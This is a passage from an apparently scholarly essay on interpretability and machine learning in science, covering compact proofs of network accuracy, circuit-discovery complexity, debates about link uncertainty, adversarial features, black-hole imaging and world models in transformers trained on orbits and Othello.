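One way to make "fully explained" precise is to ask for a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of all possible inputs right. Running the network on every input gives the exact share and requires no understanding of the network, but the resulting proof is extremely long. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of the mechanism.

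For example, on the 12-hour clock with three frequencies, the formula gives the right answer a score of 3 and every other answer a score of 0 or less. If we can show from the weights that the network's real scores never differ from the formula's by more than 1.4, then the right answer always scores at least 1.6 and every other answer scores at most 1.4. That would prove that the network gets every sum right, without our having to check all 144 pairs.

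The disadvantage of a short proof is that it has to assume the worst. Suppose the calculation has three stages and each can add an error of up to 0.6. If we know nothing else about the errors, we have to allow for all three pushing in the same direction, for a total error of 1.8. The proof then fails, because a wrong answer's score could reach 1.8 while the right answer's score falls to 1.2. The network might still be right every time, since its errors might mostly cancel out.

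Gross and colleagues studied this trade-off in 151 small, single-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They wrote 102 kinds of proof and compared the proofs' length with the accuracy they could guarantee. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding of the network gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was errors with no known structure, which accumulated from one step to the next, as in the example above. This accumulation will be much harder to avoid in transformers with dozens of layers.

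This gives "fully" a useful meaning, because we can measure how incomplete an explanation is by how much accuracy it fails to guarantee. It also shows why the neuron layer in the modular addition network mattered so much. Until someone could explain how that layer multiplied, a proof had to go through its inputs one by one, so this part of the explanation was no shorter than what it explained. But a proof of accuracy needs a definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for addition or the largest number in a list, while nobody has one for most of what people ask a language model.

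Any method is also limited in how quickly it can find circuits. GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections can form more than 10^9,780 subsets, so nobody can test them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that for many questions about circuits, such as finding the smallest one that reproduces a behaviour, no method, even one that skips most subsets, can be fast on every network unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are false. For many of these questions, the same limit applies to finding even an approximate answer.

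These results concern the worst case, which may be a network that training would never produce. A trained network may have enough structure to make the search much easier, and OpenAI's sparse models are an attempt to create such structure. The proofs rule out a fast method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network, but they don't show that people can't understand language models.

Adolfi and colleagues also found that some less ambitious tasks are easy, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one part it can't do without. We can list GPT-2's connections in any order and look for a connection where keeping everything up to and including it preserves the behaviour, but removing it as well as everything after it destroys the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a connection in about 15 tests. The resulting circuit depends on the order of the list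 and may contain thousands of connections that do nothing.

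## When does a learned relation correspond to something in the world?

Fully explaining a circuit would not show whether the pattern it responds to holds outside the training data. In the skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks, researchers could trace every weight in the responsible circuit and still learn more about when doctors mark skin than about cancer.

### Concepts, unnamed regularities and artefacts

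A pattern that a system relies on may be a property people already have a concept for, such as the irregular edge of a mole. It may be a real regularity that predicts the outcome but that nobody has a concept for. Or it may be an artefact of how people collected or processed the data, such as ink marks on the skin around a mole.

Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Paul Humphreys thought machines can discover patterns that people are not used to or cannot interpret. Ratti is less pessimistic than Humphreys about whether scientists can keep control of research that uses such machines, but accepts that shortcuts are hard to anticipate when nobody can name the cue a system is using.

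An ordinary held-out test can't distinguish a real regularity that nobody has named from an artefact of how the data were collected. Suppose a hospital scans 90% of its cancer patients on machine A and 90% of its other patients on machine B. A network that predicts cancer whenever it detects machine A's faint noise in the image will be right 90% of the time, both on the patients it was trained on and on new ones. At a hospital that assigns the machines at random, it will be right half the time. A real sign of cancer would still predict cancer at the second hospital, whether or not anyone had a name for it.

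### The argument from link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can learn about the world from a network without understanding its inner workings. She first distinguishes understanding how a model works from using the model to understand something else.

Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest free square, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can stay where only 30% of its neighbours are like it.

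People can use this model without knowing how a particular version carries out the rule. It gives the same result with coins or on a computer, and tracking a single coin's moves wouldn't teach anyone more about segregation. Similarly, a climate model may need factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), but a climate scientist need not know which standard procedure the computer uses to calculate them. Sullivan calls this kind of gap in knowledge an implementation black box.

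She accepts that someone who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out couldn't use the model to explain anything. But she argues that neural networks aren't that opaque. Developers know how they trained and tested a network, and they can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output.

According to Sullivan, Schelling's model at first failed to explain real cities for a different reason. Nobody had evidence that people move house for the same reason the coins move. The model offered only a how-possibly explanation, showing that mild preferences could produce segregation but not that they had. Researchers tested this about 20 years later and found limited support. Sullivan calls such a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about "link uncertainty".

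### Three equally opaque networks

To show that link uncertainty is the real obstacle for neural networks too, Sullivan compares three that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Input | Reported performance | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion classifier (2017) | Photographs of moles | Better than dermatologists, according to its developers | Strong, because doctors already judge moles by their appearance |
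| Deep Patient (2016) | Medical records | Raised the accuracy of disease prediction by 15% | Mixed |
| Face classifier (2018) | Photographs from dating websites | Picked out the gay person from a pair in 91% of cases for men and 83% for women | Weak |

Deep Patient's developers trained it on the records of over 700,000 people. They then tested whether it could use 76,214 patients' records up to 2013 to predict which of 78 conditions doctors would diagnose in 2014. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test didn't distinguish the people who would later be diagnosed. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. If so, some of its successes reflect what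 doctors already suspected rather than how a disease develops.

Wang and Kosinski presented their face classifier's result as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But they noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, neither of which comes from prenatal hormones. The network can therefore be as accurate as they report without providing any evidence for the theory.

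In contrast, doctors have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma, so Sullivan thinks the skin-lesion classifier can help people understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. (Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, so this applies only to some patients.) She argues that because the three networks are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why we learn more from one than from another.

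### Does opacity matter after all?

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan names Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart among the philosophers who disagree with her. One of their objections is that the comparison keeps opacity the same and varies the evidence for the link, so it can show that the link matters but not that opacity is irrelevant.

They also reject the analogy with factorials, because a single short rule gives the factorial of any number, but nobody has such a rule for recognising a handwritten 7. The function that a network learns for this task is too complicated to summarise. Saliency maps don't summarise it either, because each one covers a single image. Some saliency methods even produce similar maps after researchers scramble the network's weights.

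Räz and Beisbart mainly argue that whether an opaque network can provide understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If it means knowing that doctors could predict schizophrenia from medical records, or getting a hint about what to investigate next, they agree that such a network can provide it. But they think this reading makes Sullivan's claim rather weak. If understanding requires something close to a correct explanation of why people develop schizophrenia, we have to know what the network's predictions are based on, because the network might be accurate for the wrong reasons.

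The skin-lesion example supports Räz and Beisbart more than it supports Sullivan. The medical evidence is about moles, so it applies to a classifier only if the classifier is responding to the mole. The same evidence would exist if the classifier relied on ink instead, and the classifier might score just as well on ordinary tests. So we have to know something about the learned function before we can say how strong the link is. Räz and Beisbart seem right that link uncertainty and opacity can't be cleanly separated.

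Photographing the same moles with and without ink would show whether the ink affects the output, so no one has to examine the network's internals. The mathematical guarantees Räz and Beisbart hope for probably wouldn't help much, because the ones that Wilson and Madhow and Wang describe cover new inputs from the training distribution, where the ink is still a good sign of cancer.

### Is the model about the data or the world?

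Michael Tamir and Elay Shech make a different objection. They suggest that machine-learning models help people understand how features in the data are related, and that it is inappropriate to expect a causal explanation from the models as well. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, accepts that this is true in some contexts, but replies that scientists use relationships in data to learn about something else. On her view, the model suggests an explanation, and other evidence has to establish whether it is correct.

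She discusses a network that estimated how likely patients were to die of pneumonia. It classified people with asthma as low risk, which matched the hospital data because of how hospitals already treated them. Suppose asthma would double the risk of death from 10% to 20%, but intensive treatment cuts this by three quarters. The risk for people with asthma in the records would then be 5%, and a network that predicts 5% has learned the relationship in the data correctly. But if a doctor sent these patients home because of the prediction, their risk would be 20%.

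Whether a pattern is an artefact depends partly on the question. Among pneumonia patients who receive the usual treatment, asthma does go with a lower risk of death. But if the question is how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma, that pattern is an artefact of the treatment. Tamir and Shech could describe this case as easily as Sullivan does, and they and Sullivan disagree mostly about what to call the target. For a hospital, it is more important to decide, before testing the network, which question it should answer.

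### Toy models or phenomenological models?

Sullivan has since developed her comparison with Schelling's checkerboard into the general view that machine-learning models in science work like toy models. A toy model is extremely simple and false in many respects. In Schelling's, for example, moving house costs nothing. Neural networks aren't simple, but she argues that they also distort the things they model. For example, the skin-lesion classifier receives photographs that its developers have shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels.

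Tamir and Shech worry that such distortions make a model a worse representation of its target. Sullivan answers that a representation doesn't have to resemble its target. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted carries the same information as the original for anyone who knows how to invert them back. People need a key that translates facts about the model into true claims about the world.

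This answer is good for shrunken photographs, because the developers know how they changed them. It is less helpful when a network relies on a pattern that nobody has a concept for, since nobody has the key. Sullivan acknowledges that the key may be unknown and that opacity might start to matter at this point. She proposes judging models by whether their idealisations fail, but leaves what counts as failure to later work, so her proposal doesn't yet give scientists a way to tell a discovery from an artefact.

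Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that phenomenological models are a better comparison. These describe a regularity in observations without giving the mechanism behind it. A well-known example is the formula that Johann Balmer published in 1885 for the wavelengths of visible light from hydrogen, in nanometres:

wavelength = 364.5 × n² / (n² − 4)

Setting n to 3, 4 and 5 gives 656, 486 and 434, which match the observed lines. Balmer couldn't explain why the formula worked, and nobody else could until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913. Schelling, by contrast, had a mechanism but no evidence that it operated in real cities.

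Jensen thinks machine-learning models are in Balmer's position. They are based on observation, but people don't know what causes the relations, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare them with phenomenological models, and argue that building them requires little theory from the field they are used in. Better predictions won't necessarily reveal the mechanism. McCormick (2026) argues in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relations in the kind of data these models typically use.

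Deep Patient is more like Balmer's formula than Schelling's model, because nobody built a proposed mechanism for schizophrenia into the network. But a regularity found in observations may come from the record-keeping rather than the disease. Hydrogen gives the same lines in every laboratory, while the noise from scanner A predicts cancer at only one hospital. Researchers who find a new pattern therefore have to rule out an artefact before they look for a mechanism.

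### Parts and wholes

The n in Balmer's formula turned out to stand for an energy level of the atom, but a network's weights may not stand for anything. Sullivan cites Florian Boge's view that a network's parameters have ambiguous meanings at best and none at worst. Timo Freiesleben and colleagues agree that the individual parts usually have no meaning of their own, but argue that the model as a whole can represent something.

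Suppose three patients have identical records and later spend 2, 3 and 7 days in hospital. Because their records are identical, a model has to give all three the same prediction. Its objective is to minimize the total squared error. If it predicts 3 days, the total is 1 + 0 + 16 = 17. If it predicts 4, the average, the total is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, the lowest possible. With enough data, a model that succeeds at this objective will approximate the average stay for each kind of patient, whatever its weights mean. Researchers can then use the whole model to estimate, for instance, how the average stay changes with age.

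The average corresponds to something real, but only for the population that supplied the data, under the conditions in which people collected them. If the records show which scanner the hospital used, the model will correctly represent how often patients on scanner A have cancer.

Parts of a network do sometimes represent something. Nanda and colleagues' addition network had parts that stood for the sines and cosines of angles, but those angles belong to a method of doing arithmetic. Researchers have to test case by case whether a network that learns from observations contains parts that match the parts of what it observes.

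### Discovery without explanation

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a network's opacity matters mainly when scientists treat its output as a finding that needs justification. If they use the network only to decide what to investigate, and justify the result in some other way, they don't have to explain the network.

His example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians can describe a knot by geometric measurements and also by algebraic ones, and they suspected a connection between the two. They trained a network to predict an algebraic number called the signature from the geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there probably was a connection. They then calculated how strongly each measurement affected the loss, and found that almost everything depended on two quantities, λ and μ,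 the second of which is a complex number. From these they defined a new property, the natural slope:

natural slope = real part of λ/μ

For instance, if λ is 10 and μ is 1 + 2i, then λ/μ is 2 − 4i and the natural slope is 2. The mathematicians conjectured a relation between the natural slope and the signature. Their first version had counterexamples, but they proved a corrected one.

The network had picked up a regularity that people had no concept for, and people then created one. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so people could accept the theorem without knowing how the network worked. But this case was favourable because the data came straight from mathematical definitions, with no doctors or scanners to introduce artefacts, and a proof established that the relation held. In medicine, checking a false lead may take a clinical trial. Duede's argument also doesn't cover a hospital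 that uses the network's output itself as the diagnosis.

### Invisible features in photographs

Adversarial examples are a harder test, because people can't see the pattern at all. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. For example, an altered photograph of a dog may still look exactly like a dog while the network labels it "cat". Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the network is responding to features that do predict the label, rather than malfunctioning.

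Some arithmetic shows how a feature can be both invisible and highly predictive. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, and the brightness of each pixel varies randomly and independently by about 1 unit. Each pixel is also assigned a plus or a minus, in a pattern that is the same for every picture. In cat pictures, plus pixels are on average 0.05 units brighter and minus pixels 0.05 units darker. In dog pictures, it is the other way round. A single pixel is little help in telling cats from dogs. But if we add up these differences across all the pixels, counting the minus pixels negatively, cats score about 500 and dogs about −500, with random variation of only about 100, so the total almost always gives the right answer. Yet brightening every plus pixel in a dog picture by 0.1 units and darkening every minus pixel by the same amount, a tenth of the random variation, gives the dog the score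 of a cat.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their proposal by making a training set of photographs that looked normal to people but mostly mislabelled. They took an ordinary photograph, such as one of a dog, chose another label at random, such as "cat", and altered the photograph slightly until a trained network gave it that label. They saved the altered photograph under the new label and did the same for the rest of the training photographs. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

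On CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10% and normal training gets about 95%, the new network classified 63% of the normal photographs correctly. In a second version, the researchers gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs cats, but the new network still classified 44% of the photographs correctly.

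If the alterations had depended only on a quirk of the first network, a second network trained on the altered images would not have learned to recognise real cats. So at least some adversarial changes contain information that predicts the class of ordinary photographs, though the experiment doesn't show that all of them do.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such features are discoveries that science could investigate, or only artefacts of the way neural networks process images. The experiment can't settle this, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection. CIFAR-10 pictures are larger photographs shrunk to 32 pixels wide. If shrinking leaves a different faint trace on fur than on metal, that trace would predict the label in both sets.

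An artefact may still be informative. Red eyes in a flash photograph are an artefact, since the person's eyes aren't red, but they reliably show that the flash was close to the lens. Similarly, the trace left by shrinking a picture might give information about fur, though only in pictures shrunk in the same way.

Sullivan's approach is to look for evidence outside the network, which is sensible here. If the invisible features still predicted "cat" in photographs from other cameras, at other sizes and in other file formats, it would be hard to argue that they come from the processing. But Räz and Beisbart's point also applies, because a researcher has to isolate the features before checking whether they persist. Ilyas and colleagues showed that researchers can isolate features without being able to describe them. Even if a feature passed every check, Jensen's question of why cats have it would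 remain unanswered.

### Pictures of black holes

Astronomers face the same choice between discovery and artefact when they make pictures of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but they record so little of the incoming signal that many different pictures fit the data. A picture with just three pixels, x, y and z, shows the difficulty. Suppose the telescope measures only two sums:

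x + y = 5 and y + z = 4

The brightnesses could be (1, 4, 0), with the middle pixel brightest, or (5, 0, 4), with the middle pixel dark. A program designed to favor smooth pictures would output (2.75, 2.25, 1.75). Whether the program's picture has a bright spot in the middle therefore depends on the assumptions built into the program. But x is 1 unit brighter than z in every picture that fits the data, so the data determine that difference.

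*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes how the telescope's scientists use this idea. They make pictures with several programs and many settings, and trust the features that persist. For the black holes in the galaxy M87 and at the centre of our own galaxy, the results support a ring. Bright spots on the ring appear in different places depending on the program, so the scientists treat them as artefacts.

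None of those programs used machine learning, but Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists could trust an opaque method in the same way, without explaining it. They say the training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should keep track of the biases the method may introduce. Scientists should also test the method where they already have results to compare with. Beyond that, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

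Doboszewski and Elder support this with a network that searched the Hubble telescope's archive for asteroid trails. The network was trained on 1,488 trails that volunteers had found. It then flagged 2,487 new ones, of which scientists confirmed only 1,701, or 68%. The reliability of the final catalogue therefore came largely from the people who checked it. This fits their argument, but the network's own output deserved less trust than the catalogue.

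In another of their examples, the training data were too narrow. Researchers trained a network on simulated universes, and it learned to use a single galaxy to estimate how much matter its universe contained, to within about 10%. But a network trained on galaxies from one simulation program failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. So what the networks learned depended at least partly on the simulation program. If the researchers had used only one program, the result would have looked like a discovery about galaxies.

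This question arises with PRIMO, a machine-learning method for making images of black holes. It learns from 30,720 simulated images which fine details tend to accompany which coarse ones, then uses those relations to fill in what the telescope missed. The resulting image of M87's black hole is about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO isn't a deep neural network, and its calculations are fairly easy to follow. But the simulations are opaque, because when one doesn't match observations, astronomers often can't tell which of its assumptions is responsible.

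Two results give some reassurance about M87. A clear group of simulations matches the observations, and PRIMO could still reconstruct images of black holes when researchers trained it on random blotches instead of simulations, though it needed more components. But no simulation of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy satisfies all 11 observational constraints. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one when scientists ran it for longer.

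A sharper picture of that black hole could therefore contain fine details that come from a mistake in the simulations. Explaining PRIMO's calculations wouldn't reveal the mistake, and agreement with a second method wouldn't either if that method had learned from the same simulations.

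## What have tests of that correspondence found?

Researchers can test what a network has learned most directly in an artificial world, because they wrote its rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used simulated planets. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. But people could predict the positions of planets before Newton. Johannes Kepler did it in the 17th century by working out that each orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry didn't explain why, and it was no help with problems other than orbits. A network that predicts positions well might therefore have learned something like Newton's law, something like Kepler's ellipses, or neither.

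### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token. On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that planets stay where they are.

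The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output forces. They first gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions, using a program that searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. When the researchers gave the same task to a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times.

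The simple method had one advantage. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, m₁, but its acceleration, F/m₁ = G × m₂/r², doesn't depend on m₁. In these simulations the planets don't affect one another and the sun hardly moves, so a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path, and nobody could work out a planet's mass from its positions.

Several details of the study suggest that missing masses aren't the whole explanation. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled each orbit's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass, but the predictions were still poor. In the larger test, they included two known forces from each new system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal their relative masses. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁/e^r, which gets smaller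 with distance but still isn't Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than their evidence. The samples were five random draws of 1,000 points from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so a single function produced them all. If that function doesn't follow any short formula, a program that has to return a short formula may well return a different one for each sample. The experiment shows that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network switches between five other laws.

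### The inductive bias probe

A model might fail to predict forces only because forces are hard to learn, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They start from a world model, which they define as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

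If a network has learned to rely on these states, a little fine-tuning on a new task whose answers depend only on the state should lead it to give the same answer to any two inputs in the same state. The researchers create many small datasets for such tasks, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each, and compare the copies' answers to new inputs.

When the number of states is finite and every answer is 0 or 1, the probe has two measures, both averaged over the datasets:

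R-IB = share of same-state pairs that get the same answer

D-IB = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same answer

R stands for respecting the state, and D for distinguishing between states. For example, suppose there are four inputs, with a₁ and a₂ in state A, and b₁ and b₂ in state B. Each dataset labels each state 0 or 1 at random.

| How the fine-tuned network answers | R-IB | D-IB |
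|---|---|---|
| By state | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same for every input | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a₁ and b₁ the label of A, and a₂ and b₂ the label of B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tosses a coin for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network that answers by state gets a D-IB of only 0.5, because two different states receive the same label half the time. In the third row, a₁ always agrees with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, while the other two mixed pairs agree half the time. The average agreement is 0.75, so D-IB is 0.25. The probe needs both measures because a network that ignores its input, as in the second row, gets a perfect R-IB.

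The published D-IB scores go up to 0.99, so they can't be on this raw scale. The paper mentions rescaling but gives no formula, and a perfect score is 1 according to a table caption but 0 according to an appendix. The caption is probably right, because the rest of the paper treats higher scores as better. One rescaling that would fit is 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, which gives a network that answers by state a score of 1 on both. But a network that answers by coin toss would also get a rescaled D-IB of 1, so a high D-IB means little unless R-IB is high too.

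Orbits have infinitely many states, so the researchers used a graded version of the test. They measured how similar the network's answers were for a pair of inputs, then compared that with how similar the answers would be from a method that extrapolates from the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. But the researchers used only five solar systems and didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the test is weak evidence about whether such models can apply Newton's law when a question calls for it.

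### Ellipses or forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the design of the network, starting with the bins. Before training, each bin is represented by its own list of random numbers, so bins 3,500 and 3,501 are no more alike than bins 3,500 and 12, and the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had published, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its bin's numbers had an R² of only 0.86. When these estimates were plotted, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. A network that represents position this poorly will have difficulty computing 1/r².

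Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates themselves. But when this network predicted many steps ahead from its own predictions, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more stable. With the best amount of noise, it predicted positions more accurately than the networks with bins, however much training data they used.

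Even so, a precise representation of force didn't appear until they shortened the context, the number of past positions the network could use. Two are enough in Newtonian mechanics. If Δt is the time between positions, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun for which G × m₂ is 1, with Δt = 0.2. If it has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), its acceleration is (−1, 0), and the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Without the acceleration term, the formula would continue the planet's motion in a straight line.

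The researchers used linear probes to look for forces and for measurements of the ellipse in the network's internal activity. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activity, fitted to match some quantity.

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for ellipse measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a long context apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues it, while the one with a short context apparently computes something like a force. The long-context network was also more accurate, which Liu and colleagues attribute to an ellipse through many points being less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest error would therefore have meant choosing the one that fits ellipses, as Kepler did, over the one that computes something like Newton's force.

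This is good evidence that Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't reflect a general limit of transformers, but weaker evidence that the new network has learned Newton's law. If a layer's activity contains the previous, current and next positions, a linear probe can calculate the acceleration by rearranging the formula above, even if the network never computes it as a separate step. That wouldn't explain how the probe found the overall size of the force, though, since size isn't a weighted sum of positions. Every orbit also had the same sun, so the network could not have learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the network on new physics tasks, the test the earlier network failed.

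They also relied on knowing the answer when they chose the context. They chose two positions because Newton's equations need two, and a scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't know how many to choose. They describe a preference for recent positions as a minimal assumption, which is fair compared with systems that have Newton's laws built in.

Both networks learned something true, since the simulated planets move in ellipses and obey Newton's law. If another star passed by or a planet collided with something, a network that continues the old ellipse would be wrong, while one that computes forces could adjust if it also received the new force. Nothing in the training data distinguishes between the two descriptions, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned. Liu and colleagues changed that bias by changing the context.

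### A board inside the network

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing a disc on one of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out the colour of each disc from a list of moves therefore requires tracking all the colour changes.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. They represented the squares as arbitrary tokens and gave the model neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

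Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. At the best layer, a two-layer probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with 26.2% when the same kind of probe was applied to that layer of an untrained network. Linear probes got at least 20.4% wrong, so the researchers concluded that the network didn't represent the board in a simple linear form.

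*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes can recover the board from the network's activations if researchers label the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes for these labels are more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so a disc's colour depends on both its label and whose turn it is. Combining the two to get the colour is the XOR problem, which no weighted sum can solve. The earlier linear probes failed because researchers trained them to find colour, which the network doesn't store linearly.

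### Decodable information and used information

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Suppose one neuron copies input a, another copies input b, and the output is 1 times the first neuron plus 0 times the second. A probe can read b perfectly from the second neuron, but changing that neuron never changes the output.

A powerful probe can also compute something that the network hasn't. The list of moves determines the board, so a probe that could decode the moves and apply the rules could recover the board from any network that merely stored the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for the two-layer probes used on Othello-GPT. It is less likely because the same kind of probe did far worse on an untrained network. The linear result makes it less likely still, since a weighted sum can compute little on its own. But neither result shows that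 the network uses the board to choose moves.

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activity. They adjusted it until the probe indicated a different state for one square, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones. The predictions from before the change would have contained 2.68. For another 1,000 positions, which can't occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the network uses the represented board to predict moves.

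The researchers had to repeat the change in several layers, because when they changed only one, later layers partly restored the original disc from the unaltered parts of the calculation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) distinguishes reading a world model, which may need only one layer, from controlling it, which may need several. A failed intervention on one layer is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the information there.

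The opposite can also happen. Yavuz's capital-city neurons affected the answer but hardly varied with the question. Showing that a network uses some information requires evidence both that its activity varies with the information and that changing the activity changes the output in the corresponding way. Both kinds of evidence exist for Othello-GPT.

### Just enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result for Othello with the inductive bias probe. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But after fine-tuning on small made-up tasks that depended on the board, it scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. A transformer with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same tasks, scored 0.708 and 0.843. By these measures, training to predict moves in millions of games had not made the transformer more likely to extrapolate by board position.

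On other tasks, that training clearly helped. When the researchers fine-tuned the network to report whether the board held more black or white discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the transformer that started from random weights. So the training had taught the network something useful about the board that the probe's scores didn't reflect. One possible reason is that the probe used only 100 examples per task, all from 210 openings of ten moves each. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on such board tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they compared only five networks.

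They suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. For example, a row might have an empty square, a white disc, a black disc and one more disc at the edge. If it is Black's turn, Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc, whatever the edge disc's colour. As far as this row is concerned, the two possible boards allow the same moves.

Two results support this suggestion. The transformer distinguished less between boards with the same legal moves (D-IB of 0.458) than between boards with different ones (0.625). And when the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced often contained errors but still implied the correct set of legal moves.

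This might suggest that the network never had the complete board, but a network that does have it could produce the same result. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that networks can store states that permit the same actions close together, which limits the damage when the network confuses them. It also finds that a network can have and use a faithful map even when its behaviour suggests an incoherent one. A network fine-tuned on a few examples might therefore treat boards stored close together alike, even though it represents the difference between them.

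Li and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Vafa and colleagues'. The interventions show that a network uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves. The inductive bias probe shows that a similar network doesn't reliably use that representation for a new task after seeing a few examples. Whether Othello-GPT "has a world model" depends on whether the phrase means only the first use or also the second. The first is enough for someone who only wants legal moves, but a scientist who hopes to apply a network to new problems also needs the second.

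### Sex differences in the retina

Outside artificial worlds, researchers often know only part of the truth. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018) that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors couldn't do this and didn't know what the network was responding to.

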